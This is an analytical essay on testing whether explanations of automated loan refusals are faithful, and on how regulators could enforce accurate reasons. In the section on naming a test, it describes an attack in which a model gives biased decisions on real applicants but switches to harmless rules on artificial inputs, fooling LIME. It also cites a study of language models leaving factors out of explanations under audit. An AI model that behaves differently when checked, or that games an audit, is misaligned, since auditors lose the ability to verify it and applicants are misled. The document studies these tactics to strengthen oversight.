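Most tests change the input and record how the model responds. In the formulas below, x stands for all the applicant's details, and s(x) is how strongly the model supports the output it gave her.

- Sufficiency measures whether the cited factors alone preserve the output. It equals s(x) − s(cited factors only), and a good explanation scores close to 0.
- Comprehensiveness measures whether removing the cited factors changes the output. It equals s(x) − s(everything except the cited factors), and a good explanation scores high.
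- Infidelity applies to explanations that give each factor a weight, as LIME and SHAP do. It measures how badly those weights predict the model's response to altered inputs, and a good explanation scores close to 0.

The formula for infidelity is:

infidelity = average over many alterations of (predicted drop in score − actual drop in score)²

To get the predicted drop, the tester multiplies each factor's weight by the amount removed from that factor and adds up the results.

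Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has collateral or a guarantor. An applicant has both, so the lender approves her and explains, "You have collateral." An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If she had only her collateral, the lender would still approve her, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, a perfect result. Without her collateral, the lender would still approve her because she has a guarantor, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result.

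If the lender instead requires both, the two test results for the same explanation are reversed. Collateral alone would not be enough for approval, so sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible score. Removing the collateral would lead to a refusal, so comprehensiveness is also 1, which is the best possible score on that test.

Both tests work correctly in both cases. "You have collateral" can mean either that collateral was enough for approval or that she could not have been approved without it, and each test checks one of these claims.

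Infidelity depends heavily on which alterations the tester tries. Here are its values for the lender that accepts either collateral or a guarantor:

| Weight on collateral | Weight on guarantor | Infidelity, removing one at a time | Infidelity, removing both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the tester removes one factor at a time, the approval never changes, so the explanation that neither factor mattered comes out best. That explanation is absurd, because the decision depends only on these two factors. If the tester removes both at once, the same explanation comes out worst of the three.

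### One decision, three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They built a small model with four yes-or-no inputs, which gives a score of 20 when all four are present. They then compared three explanations, each of which put two factors at the top:

| Top two factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
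|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. Removing factor 1 lowers the score by 12, far more than removing any other single factor, so the explanation with the lowest infidelity ranks factor 1 first. But factors 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, because factor 1 has most of its effect in combination with factors 3 and 4. Adding a factor never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange. A company that could choose its test after seeing these results could have any of the three explanations certified as the most accurate.

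Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices that every test of this kind contains:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop in the score or no drop at all
- how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or by calculating a correlation

They rewrote eight published tests in these terms. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the original input with a single altered one, from which the tester has removed the cited factors, and gives a higher score for a larger drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction. Sufficiency keeps only the cited factors and gives a higher score for a smaller drop.

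Shanklin and colleagues also considered whether the conflicts arise because researchers disagree about what "faithful" means, or because they are all measuring the same thing imprecisely. They reject both explanations. All eight tests use the model's behavior to assess an explanation, but each defines a different quantity, so more precise measurement would not make their results agree. They think a requirement that explanations be faithful is incomplete until somebody decides what the explanation claims.

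The collateral example supports this view. If the lender had written "Your collateral was enough for approval," nobody would have had to argue about which test to use. A rule that requires "faithful explanations" therefore also has to specify what the reasons should tell the reader, rather than leave that to engineers.

Some tests can at least identify explanation methods that don't work. In NIST's report, Phillips and colleagues describe researchers who randomised part of an image-recognition model and compared its explanations before and after. If the explanations hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model learned in that part. But passing this test doesn't show that any particular explanation is right.

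### A bank's refusal letters

Shanklin and colleagues then examined a procedure for writing adverse action notices. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed it in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. It works like this:

1. The bank groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
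2. It chooses a reference profile that its model would approve.
3. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. It lists the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

This procedure doesn't include an accuracy test, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it is mathematically equivalent to choosing the letter that does best on one. In that test, the bank replaces different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. The best letter is the one whose listed factors are most strongly associated with improvements in her score. Shanklin and colleagues could therefore ask whether the purpose of the letter and the law behind it justify the choices within the test.

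They found good grounds for one choice, using a reference profile close to the pass mark. The letter has to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, and the official commentary on US credit law suggests comparing her with people who only just passed. This comparison also shows her what to improve to qualify, which is one of the law's purposes. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' illustration used a much stronger profile, with every input at the favourable 75th percentile.

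The choice of reference applicant would change the letter to the invented lender's applicant, who has five years of credit history and a recent move. In the earlier table, comparing her with a much stronger applicant makes her credit history the first reason listed, while comparing her with someone who barely passed with four years of history and no recent move leaves the move as the only reason.

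Comparing the applicant with a person near the pass mark doesn't always give a single answer, though. Someone with seven years of history and a recent move also scores exactly 40, and compared with that person, the applicant's only weakness is her history. Averaging everyone near the pass mark would give a single answer, but it would depend on who happened to apply.

Shanklin and colleagues left open how a letter should treat factors that matter only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and credit checks. Yet the applicant could remove all 4 points by fixing either her history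 or her credit use. If the bank had recorded her credit use incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't solve the problem either. If a bank applies the same penalty whether an application has one or both of two flaws, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one. Neither flaw would appear in her letter, just as neither collateral nor a guarantor seemed to matter when the tester removed one at a time.

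Late payments and credit checks did count against the applicant, so the letter is not false. The dispute is over which of these true reasons are the principal ones, and the law has no rule for dividing an effect that several reasons produce together. Shanklin and colleagues also left the test's other two choices for future work, and considered only refusals made by a model without human involvement. Still, their study shows that a legal setting can rule out some tests, even if it leaves more than one.

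### Objections from industry

When NIST asked for comments in 2020, several organisations doubted that anyone could enforce its explanation accuracy principle. The consulting firm PwC (2020) called it "a hard principle to comply with". It wrote that many explanation methods, including surrogate models and SHAP, are only "rough approximations", and that their accuracy is difficult to measure. Their accuracy also keeps changing because companies constantly retrain their models. PwC gave the example of Amazon, which it said might deploy thousands of models a day.

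The point about approximation is weaker for refusal letters, which have to name the main factors but not their exact weights. If a lender's explanation method can't identify the main factors, the lender has a reason to change the method or the model, because the applicant still needs to know why the lender refused her.

Retraining is also manageable, because each decision came from one version of the model. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends logs that record the model version, its inputs and its outputs. An auditor with that log and a stored copy of that version could rerun a refused application long after the lender had replaced the model. The paper also warns that logs can create privacy and surveillance risks, so a rule would have to limit who can read them and how long the lender keeps them.

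Microsoft (2020) made a good argument against a single test of explanation accuracy for all AI systems. It objected that any measure would apply only in a very narrow context, and that "universal metrics for evaluation are impractical". It advised NIST to start by asking who needs to understand a system and why. Phillips and colleagues later accepted that accuracy measures "may not be universal or absolute", and Shanklin and colleagues' results also support Microsoft on this point. But this is not a good argument against a test for refusal letters, because a law on those letters would apply in a narrow context. It covers one kind of decision and one kind of reader, and its purposes are on record.

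Haga and Vickers raised the more basic doubt that even careful experiments leave room for argument about what explains a result. They also pointed out that estimates of a variable's importance can change when its correlation with other variables changes. This is a serious problem for anyone who has only data. An auditor who can run the lender's finished model has an easier task, because she can change an applicant's income without changing the applicant's credit history, even if the two are strongly correlated among real applicants.

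### Six things a rule could require

These options can be combined, and they differ in who would do the checking:

| Requirement | Who checks | Main cost | Could a false explanation pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named accuracy test | The lender, with a regulator repeating some of the tests | Extra runs of the model | Yes, if the test checks the wrong claim or the lender games it |
| Access for outside auditors | An independent auditor | The auditor's time, and protecting trade secrets and personal data | Yes, if it is not in the sample |
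| Stated limits on each explanation | A regulator, who compares stated error rates with real ones | Low | Yes, with a warning attached |
| A model that people can read | Anyone allowed to see the model | Disclosure, and possibly less accurate decisions | Yes, but a checker would catch it easily |
| A counterfactual explanation | Anyone who can run the model | A few runs for each letter | A false one would fail, but a misleading one could pass |
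| A justification of the decision | A court or a human reviewer | Staff time for each case | Yes, easily |

### Naming a test or a method

A lender could automatically test every letter for accuracy before sending it. If changing the applicant's income left her score at 20, for example, the software would block a letter that gave her income as the reason.

Pratama and Tseng recommend this kind of safeguard for letters written by language models. In the case they audited, the model had reversed three of four factors. Three simple automatic checks would have blocked that letter, and the lender would have used a fixed template instead. But the checks compare the letter with the explanation method's output, so they can't detect an error in that output.

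A dishonest company could also build a model that passes the test. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack that exploits LIME's use of artificial inputs. The model makes biased decisions about real people but switches to harmless rules when an input looks artificial. The explanation method then reports the harmless rules. A regulator could make this harder by testing the model on real records that the company hasn't seen.

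A rule might instead approve certain explanation methods. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against the explanation requirements of the EU's AI Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as leaving out irrelevant factors, including all the relevant ones, and giving stable results. They weighted the properties by how strongly they thought each article required them. For Article 86, which covers explanations to people affected by a decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME would score 0.40.

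These scores are a reasonable guide for a developer choosing a tool, but they would make a poor legal standard. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after reviewing the research. They say the results are not proof of compliance. The final ranking was stable when they varied the legal weights, but this didn't test whether the ratings were right.

The formula also lets brevity make up for inaccuracy. Anchors scored 0.70 for faithfulness, while RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scored 0.80. Anchors still ranked slightly higher overall because its explanations are shorter.

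SHAP received the top rating for leaving out irrelevant factors, but that rating assumes exact values, and one common version of SHAP can assign importance to inputs that the model never uses. A rule that only required SHAP would therefore allow a letter that wrongly cited the applicant's income as a reason for denial. A safer rule would set a standard for the letters and let lenders choose how to meet it.

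### Giving auditors enough access

Applicants could try to check explanations themselves by pooling their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor who sees only the model's decisions and explanations for a sample of cases. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for people similar to the applicant. To check it, the auditor must find other people who are similar enough and see whether the model treated them as the rule predicts.

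Those people are hard to find. Suppose an explanation covers only applicants who are similar to this one on every input. If a tenth of all applicants are similar enough on any one input, and the inputs are unrelated, then one applicant in 100 is similar enough on two inputs. With ten inputs, it is one in 10 billion, and there are fewer people than that on Earth. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that when explanations cover such small groups, an auditor may need an "exorbitant" number of cases. They conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations of complex models this way, even with help from a campaigning organisation. Their result doesn't cover SHAP, whose explanations don't specify a group of similar people.

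*Rule of Thumb* (2026) is more optimistic about explaining a model from the outside. It proposes a method that uses only the model's past outputs, so a regulator wouldn't need the company's permission to run the model. This could help an investigator find signs of illegal behaviour. But past outputs can't always separate two factors that rise together. In the surrogate model example, the three applicants' incomes and credit histories rose together, so no method could tell from the scores alone which factor the lender used.

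An auditor who can run the model can create a similar applicant instead of waiting for one. She can also check a random sample of letters rather than all of them. If 10% of a lender's letters are false, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false letter. If only 1% are false, she needs about 300 letters for a 95% chance.

The auditor also has to decide which factors to check. Suppose she can make 100 checks and uses them all on factors that the letters mention. A lender can then hide the effect of age by leaving it out of the letters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that she can remove this incentive by reserving a small share of her checks for factors chosen without regard to the explanation. For example, she might use 90 of the 100 checks on factors in the letters and the other ten on factors outside them. Tests with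 five language models on four benchmarks were consistent with this, although the models didn't reliably infer the incentive until the researchers stated it explicitly.

Companies will worry about their trade secrets, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also raises security and privacy concerns about external audits. These are good reasons to bind auditors to confidentiality, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether, since an auditor can run most of these tests without seeing the model's code.

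### Stating the limits of an explanation

A less demanding rule would require each explanation to come with its date, the model version, the method that produced it and that method's error rate. The date matters because a correct statement can soon become false. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a vendor that documented its model as accepting only text. Within about three weeks, the vendor had added experimental image input and released a new version, so anyone who repeated the old statement without a date was wrong. The paper labels each claim with its source, such as the vendor's documentation, the program's code or the paper's own measurements, so that readers know how to check it.

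Stating an explanation method's limits would help an auditor or a loan officer, who sees many explanations and can learn how far to trust them, but a refused applicant sees only one. If her letter says "Your income is too low (this method is correct 90% of the time)", she doesn't know whether hers is one of the 10% that are wrong. The regulator can check the 90% figure by sampling letters, but a letter that gives a false reason complies with the rule as long as the stated rate is right.

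### Requiring models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this checking by using models that people can read, such as small decision trees, short lists of rules and simple scoring formulas. As Phillips and colleagues summarise her position, nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model is equally accurate. Rudin argues that in many cases readable models make no worse decisions, though some researchers expect them to. Górski reports that banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough.

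Rudin's condition would be hard to apply literally, because it is very difficult to prove that no good readable model exists. A regulator could more easily require a lender to build a readable model, compare it with the opaque one on the same data and publish the difference in accuracy. If the opaque model prevents only a few more defaults in every 10,000 loans, the lender will have trouble justifying the loss of reliable explanations.

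The best objection, from Haga and Vickers, is that a model can be readable in principle but not in practice. NIST's draft classed regressions as self-explanatory, and a regression is a weighted sum, but it can have thousands of variables. Suppose a lender's formula has 2,000 inputs and each takes the same small amount off an applicant's score. A letter that gave four of these inputs as reasons would be accurate but would account for only 0.2% of the deduction. A rule on readable models therefore needs to limit their size as well as their type.

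A lender can still send a false letter when its model is readable, as the example of the invented lender's one-line formula shows. The false letter is easy to detect, but only for someone who can see the formula, so the rule would have to give either the applicant or an auditor the right to see it.

### Explaining what would have changed the decision

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues consider counterfactual explanations sufficient, and these suit companies that want to keep their models secret. The explanations still have to describe the model's behaviour correctly, which an auditor can check by making the stated change to the input and running the model again.

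This check is quick and clear, but a lender can get around it by adding a true condition to a false one. "You would have passed with 20,000 more in income and two more years of credit history" is correct, since the two years alone would take the applicant from 20 to 40. But it still leads her to look for a better-paid job, which would make no difference. So the rule should require every part of a counterfactual to be necessary. The auditor would test this by removing one part at a time. This applicant would still pass without the extra income, so the letter would fail.

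Choosing between true counterfactuals is harder to police. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of Alice, whose lender tells her she would have been accepted if she had earned more and worked for two more years. She would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the one about gender.

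A lender that announces its preference only after seeing the options can hide this more easily. In another of the paper's examples, the explanation with the fewest changes involves gender, but the one with the smallest total change does not. Both are reasonable ways to choose an explanation, so an auditor shown only the second would see nothing wrong. The paper recommends standard procedures that others can reproduce, because detecting selective explanations afterwards is unreliable. A regulator could set the procedure before lenders make any decisions. It could also require a test of whether changing only a protected characteristic, such as gender, would reverse a refusal.

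Counterfactuals can also go out of date. The applicant may wait two years for her credit history to grow, then find that the lender has retrained its model and now requires eight years instead of seven. The letter was true when she received it. A rule meant to help people qualify later would have to make lenders honour these statements for some period, or at least say clearly that their criteria may change.

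### Justifying the decision instead

Górski argues that explaining the model is the wrong goal when the reader is a consumer. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, not to describe what went on in her brain or mind during the case. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions the same way, by referring to the applicant's circumstances, the law and the loan contract.

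Górski also compares a credit score to the testimony of an expert witness. A Polish court can rely on an expert's opinion but can't justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal just by pointing to a score. According to research that Górski cites, the Berlin data protection authority was the first to take the view that automated decisions need a justification.

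Justifications help applicants by giving them a reasoned argument to answer, whereas people without technical training often don't know what to make of the output of LIME or SHAP. Justifications also expose rules that a lender can't defend. The invented lender would have to explain why someone should lose 30 points for moving house, which an accurate explanation of the model would not require.

But a justification can be convincing even if it had nothing to do with the decision. A reviewer who checked only the facts and the logic would approve the explanation "Your income is too low" for an applicant with a modest income, even though the scoring formula ignores income. Language models would make such justifications easy to produce, and Górski acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact. As a safeguard, Górski proposes a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge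 of how the scoring system works.

A rule could keep justifications honest by making decisions depend on them. For example, a lender would give a rejected applicant the real reasons for the model's decision, and if she objected, a loan officer would decide again and justify the new decision in writing. If he cited her income, she could show him a new payslip, and he would have to change his mind or find another reason. This review would cost far more than an automatic letter, so a lender could probably afford it only for disputed refusals.
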